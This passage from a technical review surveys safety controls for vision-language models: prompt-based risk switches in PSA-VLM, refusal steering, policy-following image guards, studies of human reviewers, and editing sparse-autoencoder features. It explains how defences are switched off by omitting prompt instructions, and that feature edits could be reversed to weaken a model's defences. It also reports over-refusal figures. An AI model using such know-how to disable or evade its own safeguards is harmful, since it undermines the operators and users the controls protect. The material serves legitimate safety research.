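| Rewrite the policy | All that the new wording treats differently | Operator, with testing by the developer | The ability to follow rules that were not in its training |

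Correcting one case is the safest of these, but a side path can still keep the refusal in place. Correcting only some of the concepts can also make a right decision wrong, as happened with the bird photographs.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard for language models that accepts a list of active categories and a sensitivity threshold with every request, so one operator can serve a school and a hospital with the same model. Whoever writes the request controls these settings, so the operator has to stop ordinary users from editing them.

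### PSA-VLM's instructions and switches

An operator controls PSA-VLM through the prewritten warnings that the system adds to prompts, one for each risk type and level. These are the warnings for "privacy", slightly shortened.

| Level | Instruction added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | The image may contain a privacy risk. Respond cautiously, keep such content out of the answer, and give the user positive guidance. |
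| 2 | The image contains a privacy risk. Respond with the same caution, and refuse if necessary. |
| 3 | The image contains a serious privacy risk. Refuse, beginning with "I'm sorry, but I can't". |

The 18 instructions show which corrections can matter. At level 3, the instructions for all six types order the model to refuse, so correcting "privacy" to "fairness" changes the stated reason but not the decision. At level 2, the same correction removes the permission to refuse, because "fairness" is the only type without it. If a reviewer lowers the painting from level 3 to level 1, the model is no longer ordered to refuse, but it is still told to avoid "such content", and the user may get a vague reply. Only a correction to "clean" removes the instruction altogether.

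The operator switches off a defence by leaving its instruction out of the prompt, without changing the network itself. Liu and colleagues write that this can turn off only the defence against pornography. They also describe a switch for reading CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. A company might block CAPTCHA reading in a commercial product because of the legal risk, while a non-profit group running the model privately might allow it in order to improve the model's reading of text in images.

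The published categories are too coarse for either switch, because removing the instructions for "illegal risk" would allow pornography, CAPTCHAs and jailbreak attempts together. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they separate the three. An operator would need a finer classifier or a second detector.

The evidence for the switches is one pair of answers for each risk type, one with the defence on and one with it off. In the privacy example, a user asks for a short résumé of a man in a hard hat. The model refuses when the defence is on and, when it is off, guesses that he is a construction worker or an engineer. In the fairness example, a woman holds a sign that reads "I am not a virus." The model infers that she may have a virus when the defence is off and refuses to describe the picture when it is on, so neither setting gives the user an accurate description of her protest.

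In the example for "misleading content", a user asks whether a cake is stale because someone left it out too long. With the defence on, the model replies that the picture doesn't show whether the cake is stale. With the defence off, the model answers yes. An operator who turned off this category to reduce refusals would also get more false answers.

Six chosen pairs show that the switches can work, but not how often a corrected label leads to the intended answer or whether the other defences keep working when one is off. A tester could check the other defences by turning off each type in turn and recording the refusal rate for pictures of all six types. In a well-separated system, only the rate for the disabled type would change.

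Turning off one risk type probably weakens protection against others somewhat, because PSA-VLM's classifier divides its probability among the types and the system appears to act on only one. Suppose someone uploads an intimate photograph of a former partner, and the classifier gives "illegal risk" 0.55 and "privacy" 0.40. If the operator of an adult website has turned off "illegal risk", the system adds no instruction, and the privacy defence isn't triggered even though it is still on. A separate yes-or-no score for each type would avoid this.

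### Teaching a model what to refuse

An operator of PSA-VLM can choose only among categories the developer provided. *Steering to Say No* addresses cases where the operator needs a different restriction. Its motivating example is a question about trading bitcoin, which a model might properly answer where trading is legal and refuse where it is not.

The paper's method, CR-VLM, encodes a restriction in examples. The operator supplies questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse, 200 of each in the experiments. The method appends the opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry,", to each forbidden question and measures the average change in the model's internal states. A small added network then learns to produce a similar change for forbidden questions and to leave allowed ones alone:

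*h*′ = *h* + α*p*Δ

Here *h* is the original state, Δ is the change the network predicts, α is a learned strength, and *p* is a gate that should be close to 0 for allowed questions. The VLM's own weights do not change, so an operator can lift the restriction by removing the small network.

The tests used school subjects in place of policies. Under the "biology" restriction, the model should answer questions about biology and refuse those about other subjects. The researchers compared CR-VLM with three alternatives: stating the restriction in the prompt, fine-tuning the model, and Persona, a steering method that derives its direction from a prompt asking for refusals. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by people. Each cell gives the percentage of forbidden questions refused, then the percentage of allowed questions wrongly refused.

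| Allowed subject | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Persona | CR-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (ScienceQA) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 54.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 0.5 |
| Physics (ScienceQA) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 |
| Geography (ScienceQA) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 0.0 |
| Mathematics (MMMU) | 18.0 / 35.0 | 23.5 / 2.0 | 31.0 / 34.5 | 97.0 / 9.5 |
| Art theory (MMMU) | 28.5 / 4.5 | 92.0 / 0.0 | 33.5 / 27.5 | 97.5 / 1.5 |
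| Geography (MMMU) | 21.0 / 32.0 | 32.5 / 1.0 | 33.0 / 44.0 | 93.0 / 4.0 |

With CR-VLM, the four VLMs tested refused 79.5% to 99.5% of forbidden questions and wrongly refused 0% to 10.5% of allowed ones. Fine-tuned models sometimes refused more of the forbidden questions. Under the art-theory restriction, fine-tuned InstructBLIP refused 98.0% of forbidden questions but also 46.5% of allowed ones, compared with 85.0% and 2.5% with CR-VLM.

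The prompt's failure is surprising because PSA-VLM controls the same base model through its prompt. One likely reason for the difference is that PSA-VLM's classifier has already identified the category, so the instruction only has to make the model refuse. In the school-subject tests, the model also had to identify whether a question was about biology.

The results are strong for this task, but it differs from enforcing a typical safety policy. A school assistant that answers only biology questions needs a list of what to allow, whereas most safety policies allow everything except a few things. The training and test questions also came from the same two collections, and the researchers tested one restriction at a time. They acknowledge that they tested restrictions by subject area rather than explicit policies such as legal rules, for which they found no standard benchmark.

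The restriction is also hard to inspect, because an auditor can read the 400 examples but not the rule the network learned from them. If every forbidden example concerns bitcoin, the network might learn to refuse questions about bitcoin, trading, or money in general. An operator who wants an exception has to collect new examples and retrain the network.

The operator also has to test allowed questions, because testing only forbidden ones wouldn't show whether the model refuses allowed ones too. During training, a penalty keeps the average change for allowed questions distinct from the change for forbidden ones. When an ablation removed this penalty, LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused at least 93% of forbidden questions in every subject, but it also refused between 80.5% and 100% of the allowed ones.

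### Rewriting the policy in words

A guard that reads its policy as text would be easier to inspect and change. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image guard that is meant to follow policies written by its users without retraining. But according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), image guards are usually trained and tested under one fixed policy, including LlavaGuard, which its developers advertise as configurable. A guard trained this way may keep applying the categories it learned even when a user gives it a different policy.

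A tester can check whether a guard follows a changed policy by keeping the picture the same and changing only the policy. If a museum's policy allows nude paintings and a primary school's doesn't, the verdict on the same nude painting should change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) provides a benchmark for this test, with 28 policy variants built from seven risk categories and five moderation settings. It also trains guards on randomised policies so that they rely less on a rule's usual position or identifier.

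Even a guard that reads the policy may misapply it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests models on 2,166 image-text pairs, using 93 rules from public platform policies and 92 relations between them. The models could identify some of the relevant evidence but often failed to combine it into a justified decision. So if an operator adds an exception for art, the guard might recognise that a picture is a painting and still refuse it. After each policy change, the operator should rerun a fixed set of cases that includes paintings the guard should now release and photographs it should still refuse.

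### Do people override well?

An override also depends on the reviewer, who may trust a wrong label (automation bias) or ignore a correct one.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment with 450 people in Germany, recruited online, who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones and had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. One group of 150 worked without AI. A second group saw one provision suggested by an AI, with a short reason. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For both assisted groups, the AI's advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

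| AI's advice | Correct with one suggestion and a reason | Correct with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw a single suggestion did much worse than people who saw both sides. Plausible mistakes, such as a closely related provision, hurt performance most. When the advice was right, people who saw both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204, and the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

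A refusal log with one label and one reason could also mislead people, since it resembles the format that misled them here. But both posts were illegal whichever provision the participant chose, so the experiment shows how well people correct a category, not how well they spot a harmless item that the AI has flagged. Choosing the right category also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

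Professional moderators were harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 text posts each. The posts came in three formats: alone, with the rule the post supposedly broke, or with the offending words marked and tagged, for instance as the target of an insult. In each format, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation.

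The tagged words saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while the rule alone saved no time. Neither changed their accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts or those with wrong explanations. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they read the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. PSA-VLM's "illegal risk" is closer to the rule than to the tagged words, so experienced reviewers might ignore it too. The comparison favours explanations in one respect, because people had written or checked them, whereas the best model available at the time got its explanations right only about half the time.

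Expertise may account for much of the difference between these two studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Many of the nine tested paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests these participants had little incentive to check the AI's recommendations. Its comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of incentives or task difficulty.

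People may also read more into a picture's label than it means. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged whether claims in posts with pictures were true, and some saw labels on the AI-generated pictures. Those who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures, but less accurate on true claims with AI-generated pictures and on false claims with pictures made by people. They seem to have treated a label about the picture's origin as evidence about the claim. A reviewer could make the same mistake by treating the label "nudity", which is true of the painting, as proof that the request is harmful.

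None of these studies tested people overriding a multimodal safety module. A useful next experiment would give trained reviewers a mix of correct and incorrect refusals, vary the information shown beside each picture, and separately count the refusals they wrongly uphold and the requests they wrongly release.

### When a correction removes protection

The earlier example of 10,000 requests, in which the module refused 294 harmless requests and 190 risky ones, shows why both counts matter. If reviewers check every refusal and judge 90% of each kind correctly, they will allow about 265 harmless requests and 19 risky ones. If the operator instead turns off "illegal risk", which accounted for 140 wrong refusals and 60 right ones, and no other category catches those requests, the module will allow all 200, including the 60 risky ones.

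| Action | Harmless requests still refused | Risky requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 10 |
| Reviewers check every refusal | 29 | 29 |
| Operator turns off "illegal risk" | 154 | 70 |

Careful review removes nine-tenths of the wrong refusals but nearly triples the number of risky requests that get an answer. The category switch removes fewer wrong refusals and lets more risky requests through, but it requires no reviewers. The right choice depends on how much harm the risky requests could cause, since a few extra nude pictures may be acceptable but a few extra explosives recipes would not be.

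The person who faces a refusal should therefore be able to override it only for some risks. If the filter protects the user from seeing something unpleasant, as a nudity filter often does, the user can reasonably turn it off. If it protects other people, such as a stranger whom someone wants to identify from a photograph, the user shouldn't be able to turn it off, because the user may be the person it is meant to stop. CAPTCHA reading is harder to classify, since it could help a person who can't see the puzzle as well as someone running thousands of fake accounts. Liu and colleagues leave that choice to whoever deploys the model. On a privately run copy, nobody else could enforce it anyway, because the deployer can delete the warning from the prompt.

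A log of overrides lets others check how people use this authority. Each entry should record who made the change, the old and new values, the reason, and which requests it covers. The log should keep a reviewer's decision on one case separate from any standing rule. If 50 reviewers have each corrected the "photograph" concept to "no" for a painting, the operator has good reason to retrain that concept or adjust its threshold, but should test the change on real photographs before adopting it.

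Most of these settings are easy to reverse. An operator can put PSA-VLM's instruction back in the prompt or remove CR-VLM's added network. But restoring a filter doesn't take back an answer a user has already read. For categories where one answer could do serious harm, an operator could require a second person's approval before switching off a defence, and set the defence to switch back on after a fixed period.

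## Does editing a model's internal features give reliable control?

Most of the overrides described so far change a setting outside the model. CR-VLM changes the model's internal states, but it does so by a rule that nobody can read. Suppose an operator could instead split the internal state for the painting of a nude into named parts, find "sexual act" among them, weaken that part and let the model continue. The operator could then see the reason for the refusal and change it by editing the same part.

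### Breaking a state into parts

A single number in an internal state seldom stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the state as a sum of directions from a long list, using only a few of them at a time. Its encoder finds how much of each direction the state *h* contains, and its decoder rebuilds the state from those amounts:

*c* = σ(*W*(enc) *h* + *b*(enc))

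*ĥ* = *W*(dec) *c* + *b*(dec)

Here σ turns negative amounts into zero. Researchers call each amount in *c* a feature, which is a different use of the word from the image features that a vision encoder produces. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*c*ᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the second penalises using many features at once. Another version, the TopK autoencoder, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest features.

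An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. With a concept dictionary, researchers choose the concepts first and compute a direction for each from examples. Every direction then has a name, but the model may not use those concepts in its own processing.

Steering with either tool means decomposing the state into parts, weakening some of them and rebuilding the state. For example, if a state contains three units of "weapon" and two of "kitchen", an operator removes the weapon by subtracting three times the "weapon" direction. Anything the named parts fail to capture usually stays in the state, and it may still contain information about the weapon.

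### DACO: 15,000 concepts with automatic labels

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, combine a dictionary with autoencoders in a system called DACO. They took about 15,000 concepts from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, and searched a large collection of captioned pictures for examples of each. CLIP, a model that measures how well texts and images match, gave each concept one score *s* for the picture and another for the caption. Luo and colleagues combined the two:

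distance = √(−[ln *s*(picture) + ln *s*(caption)])

A pair has a small distance only if both parts match. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a distance of 1.55, while two scores of 0.5 give 1.18, even though the averages are the same. For each concept, the researchers kept the 50 closest pairs and drew another 50 at random from the most distant quarter. The resulting dataset has more than 400,000 caption-image pairs.

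They ran the VLM on these pairs and recorded its states at five layers a little past the middle of the language model. A concept's direction is the average state for its close pairs minus the average for its distant pairs. Refusal directions are also computed by subtracting one average state from another.

A larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, then scored how harmful or harmless each concept was, using sample captions and pictures. Luo and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each layer, starting its directions from the concept directions instead of random ones. They counted a trained feature as undesirable or desirable if its direction was close to the average direction of the top-ranked concepts of that kind.

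DACO edits the state while the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer. It reduces each undesirable feature to zero, adds 0.7 to each desirable feature and leaves the others unchanged. The increase is the same whether or not the request is harmful.

The table shows results on two sets of harmful requests, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, and on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with pictures. Another model, Qwen3Guard, scored safety as 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 0 for an unsafe one. Each cell gives the average score without and with DACO.

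| Model | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.652 / 0.984 | 0.543 / 0.841 | 0.546 / 0.521 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.669 / 0.995 | 0.203 / 0.803 | 0.346 / 0.331 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.719 / 0.987 | 0.649 / 0.970 | 0.663 / 0.620 |

These gains are large relative to the loss of 1.5 to 4.3 points on MMMU. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look risky, over-refusal rose from 9% to 11% with DACO, while it was 22% with a safety instruction in the prompt. DACO increased the time per token by about 15%.

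Refusal rates miss some side effects. In one MOSSBench example, a user wants an advertisement for a family beach holiday, and the picture contains cigarettes. With DACO, the model warns that smoking is harmful before it writes the advertisement. This counts as compliance, but the edit has changed a harmless answer. In another example, the model rightly declines to explain how to conquer a small country, but also writes the garbled sentence "I always don't think that is just a joke".

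The results don't show that each named concept controls what its name suggests. DACO edits features in two large groups, so the edit doesn't use the names individually. Luo and colleagues list the most active features for three harmful requests, about unlicensed advice, economic harm and violence. The feature nearest to "aggressiveness" appears for all three, so it may respond to the wording of jailbreaks in general. Another listed feature is nearest to "quotation", which would do little to help an auditor understand why the model refused.

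Some of the gain may also come from making the model more likely to refuse any request. The labelling model's instructions give "refusal" as an example of a desirable concept, scored at 0.99. If features near "refusal" ended up in the desirable group, DACO strengthens them on every request. A simpler method that only subtracts undesirable concepts, without an autoencoder, raised Qwen2.5-VL's JailBreakV score from 0.543 to 0.752, so removing concepts probably accounts for much of the effect. Testing DACO without strengthening desirable features would show how much.

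### A dictionary for robots

A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a smaller dictionary for such models and for robots that a VLM directs. A VLM listed the objects in training scenes, and a language model wrote about 40 instructions about each object, such as "Carry the empty gasoline can to the refill station." The direction for "gasoline" is the one along which the robot model's internal states varied most across the gasoline instructions. The default dictionary has 128 concepts. The language model also gave each concept a harm weight *w* between 0 and 1.

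At each decision, SAFE-Dict finds the amount *z*ᵢ of each concept in the state and adds up the harmful ones:

harm score = Σ *w*ᵢ|*z*ᵢ|

If the score exceeds a threshold of 0.85, SAFE-Dict weakens the eight concepts that contribute most by 60%:

*z*ᵢ′ = (1 − 0.6) *z*ᵢ

The method then rebuilds the state and adds back whatever the dictionary did not capture. Suppose "gasoline" has a weight of 0.9 and an amount of 0.8, and "stove" has a weight of 0.3 and an amount of 0.7. Their weighted sum is 0.93, which is over the threshold, so their amounts are reduced to 0.32 and 0.28. The robot continues from the altered state.

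An engineer could easily read a log of these numbers and see which concept pushed the score over the threshold. But the formula has no term for combinations of concepts. An instruction to move gasoline away from a stove involves the same two concepts as an instruction to put it on one, so the scores differ only if the amounts happen to differ. The formula also ignores the sign of each amount, so a state that points directly away from "gasoline" raises the score as much as one that points towards it. Wen and colleagues take the absolute value because their method for finding directions leaves the sign arbitrary.

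Even so, the method did well in the paper's tests. On household tasks altered to include hazards, the robot model OpenVLA carried out 84.7% of the dangerous instructions with no defence, and its success rate on ordinary tasks was 78.6%. With a safety prompt, these figures fell to 41.2% and 67.4%. With SAFE-Dict, they were 7.8% and 75.8%. A dictionary built from a different benchmark helped less. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the rate of dangerous actions from 73.4% to 27.6%, while a dictionary built for those tasks lowered it to 10.9%.

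Results on longer tasks are harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues report that 59.2% of tasks reached their goal with SAFE-Dict, and that 72.5% reached it safely. By their definitions, the safe completion rate can't exceed the overall completion rate, so the 72.5% may be a share of a smaller group of tasks.

They acknowledge that the dictionary covers only hazards someone could anticipate, and that it doesn't address unstable motors or perception errors. They also report that suppressing a single concept mainly affected tasks involving that hazard. This finding is closer to what an operator needs than DACO's results, which come from editing many features at once.

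### Most features are hard to read, hard to steer or both

DACO and SAFE-Dict assume that a direction that matches a concept also controls it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues) tests this assumption on an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the states of a CLIP image encoder.

Each feature received two scores. For interpretability, an automatic tool found the concept that best matched the pictures activating the feature and rated the match. For steerability, LLaVA was shown a blank white picture with the feature set to a high value and asked for one word describing the picture. The closer the word was in meaning to the feature's concept, the higher the score. Raising the "dishwasher" feature made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher", but raising the "rubble" feature made it answer "Shadow".

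| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |

About 19% of features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability. Because the cutoffs are averages, many features would fall below them even in an excellent autoencoder, so the relation between the scores is more informative. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49% were also above average in steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. A clear label is therefore only a slight sign that changing the feature will have the expected effect.

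An operator may also find no feature for the concept they want to adjust, such as "painting of a nude." The autoencoder covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists drawn from the kind of pictures it was trained on.

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy is to keep the 30,000 features with the best combined scores, delete the others and add a named feature for each missing concept. They train the added features to match the concepts CLIP detects in a picture, and to change the rebuilt state so that the encoder can recover the concept from it.

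They report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three models. Their published scores support a steerability gain nearer 12%, because the scores for one model, LLaVA-MORE, rose by about 7%, not the stated 14%. The gain was largest for LLaVA-1.5, whose steerability score with all other features set to zero rose from 0.198 to 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of that rise came from deleting the worst features, which raises the average of the rest. The retained features averaged 0.263 and the new named ones 0.231. All these tests involve describing or generating pictures, so they don't show whether such features can control refusals.

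### Four measurements of control

In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety benchmark should report four properties of a model's internal safety signal as well as its behaviour. They call the result a controllability profile:

- Detectability: can a probe read the safety state from the model's internal states?
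- Cross-modal specificity: does the signal depend on the image and text together?
- Intervention sensitivity: does editing a feature change the signal or the answer?
- Selectivity: does the same edit leave harmless inputs alone?

They score these separately because a model may do well on one and badly on another. Their test case is implicit toxicity, a form of joint risk, which they distinguish from openly harmful inputs and from harmless ones. They tested LlavaGuard, an image guard that writes reasons with its verdicts, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general VLM. For each model, they trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features on its layer 24 states.

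To isolate what comes from the combination, they ran each input three times, once complete, once with only the image and once with only the text. For the state *h*, the interaction is

*r* = *h*(image and text) − *h*(image) − *h*(text) + average *h* for harmless inputs

The calculation for a single feature resembles the earlier one for the robot and the hot hob, except that an average over harmless inputs replaces the fourth combination. Suppose a feature has a value of 9 for the full input, 2 for the image alone, 3 for the text alone and 1 on average for harmless inputs. Its interaction is 9 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 5. If the text alone had also given 9, the image alone 0 and the harmless average 0, the interaction would be 0. Park and colleagues ranked features by the average size of their interaction on implicitly harmful inputs.

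### A signal that ignores the picture

They trained one probe on the ordinary states and another on the interaction *r*. The table gives each probe's accuracy on new groups of examples, then the average probability it assigned to implicit harm when the text was the only input. The last column is their measure of how often the signal depended on both inputs.

| Model and probe | Accuracy | Implicit harm, text only | Cross-modal |
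|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, ordinary state | 33.4% | 0.870 | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard, interaction | 98.4% | 0.017 | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5, ordinary state | 88.2% | 0.824 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5, interaction | 64.2% | 0.716 | 21.0% |

For Qwen3.5, the probe on the ordinary state relied on the text rather than the combination of text and picture. It gave implicit harm an average probability of 0.812 with the picture and 0.824 without it. Tests that always include the picture would miss this problem and make the probe look like an excellent safety monitor.

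LlavaGuard's interaction probe did much better, with its probability falling from 0.862 to 0.017 without the picture. But the probe can't show what LlavaGuard's verdict depends on, because the interaction comes from three separate runs and the model never computes it when handling a request.

### Deleting features and sparing harmless inputs

Park and colleagues then edited the features and measured the result with a third classifier, which uses the autoencoder's features to give a probability for each of the three classes. The harm signal below is the average probability of implicit harm that this classifier gives to implicitly harmful inputs.

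In LlavaGuard, zeroing the top 5% of selected features cut the harm signal from 87.3% to 0.0%. Copying 30% of the features from implicitly harmful inputs into harmless ones raised the harmless inputs' probability of implicit harm from 9.4% to 83.7%. In Qwen3.5, zeroing 5% cut the harm signal from 88.7% to 12.3%, but zeroing 20% cut it only to 69.4%, so an operator who zeroed more features to strengthen the effect would have weakened it.

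Selectivity depends on what the same edits do to harmless inputs. The researchers next tested what they call clamping, which sets a fixed number of top-ranked features to zero. The "harmless" columns show the average probability the classifier gave to "harmless" for truly harmless inputs.

| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard: harm signal | LlavaGuard: harmless | Qwen3.5: harm signal | Qwen3.5: harmless |
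|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 5.6% |

In LlavaGuard, clamping removed the signal without affecting harmless inputs only when four to eight features were clamped. With one or sixteen features clamped, the classifier labeled every harmless input as harmful. In Qwen3.5, small edits did not remove the signal and larger ones severely disrupted the classification of harmless inputs, so the researchers found no range of edit sizes that removed the signal while sparing harmless inputs.

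Ranking was a poor guide to which feature to edit. Removing only feature 1519, which ranked sixth among the features the classifier uses, eliminated LlavaGuard's harm signal without disrupting harmless inputs. Removing the top-ranked feature also eliminated the signal but disrupted every harmless case. Subtracting the difference between the average implicitly harmful state and the average harmless one worked as well as removing feature 1519, so for LlavaGuard the autoencoder offered no clear advantage over ordinary steering.

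The edit may also not be selective even in the range where it appears to be. With 32 features removed, the classifier labelled both harmless and implicitly harmful inputs as implicitly harmful. If it labelled every input as harmless with eight removed, it would produce exactly the figures in the table, a signal of 0% and a perfect score on harmless inputs. A tester could rule this out by checking that the classifier still recognises openly harmful inputs after the edit.

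### Why the answers hardly changed

Park and colleagues next tested whether an edit changes what LlavaGuard writes. At layer 24, while the model was generating its answer, they removed the part of the state that lay along the selected feature directions *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − α Σ (*h* · *d*)*d*

The edit has no effect when α is 0 and full strength when α is 1. The test used 200 joint risks from HoliSafe and 200 harmless requests, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges.

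| Strength α | Unsafe answers, GPT-5.2 | Unsafe answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 92.0% | 83.5% |

At full strength, unsafe answers fell by 7 out of 200 according to one judge and by 15 according to the other. Chance could explain the drop of 7. Neither strength caused any failures on the harmless requests.

The internal effect was thus 87 points, while the behavioural effect was 3.5 to 7.5 points. They differ partly because the two tests measured different things. The harm signal comes from a classifier that the researchers trained, and LlavaGuard doesn't use this classifier to produce its answers. Deleting features that the classifier uses is bound to affect its output. The feature with the highest interaction score had no measurable effect when removed, because the classifier doesn't use it.

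Park and colleagues give three further reasons. The edit during generation was weaker than deleting features. The model could compensate for a change at one layer as it continued writing. The judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so an answer could become milder without counting as safe.

It is also unclear what the harm signal represents. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing were separate in text-only models. If the features in LlavaGuard record that an input is harmful, removing them could make the model worse at detecting harm, which may not make its answers safer.

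DACO's much larger effect on behaviour is compatible with these results. DACO edits five layers instead of one, and it both strengthens desirable features and removes undesirable ones. Its test requests also include many jailbreaks whose text makes the hostile intent plain, unlike the text in HoliSafe's joint risks. Running DACO on those 200 joint risks, with and without the pictures, would show whether its features respond to the combination of picture and text or mostly to the text.

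### What an operator could rely on

Park and colleagues present their profile as a way to compare models and say it is not a safety certificate. The results cover only one layer, one kind of feature and particular edits, so other choices might reveal selective control in Qwen3.5. The two models differ in training and purpose, so the comparison can't show why only one has a selective range. The tests require access to a model's internals, and operators may have to repeat them after every update. Park and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of effects as an edit grows, for both harmful and harmless inputs.

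Operators also have to guard access to such controls, because someone could reverse the edit. Luo and colleagues warn that DACO could be used to weaken a model's defences, for example by strengthening the features it normally removes.

All the safety tests above edit features to prevent harmful answers or actions. For the painting, the operator needs an experiment with the opposite aim. The operator would weaken the feature that seems responsible for wrong refusals, then count how many of the wrongly refused requests the model now answers and how many requests involving real pornography it also answers.
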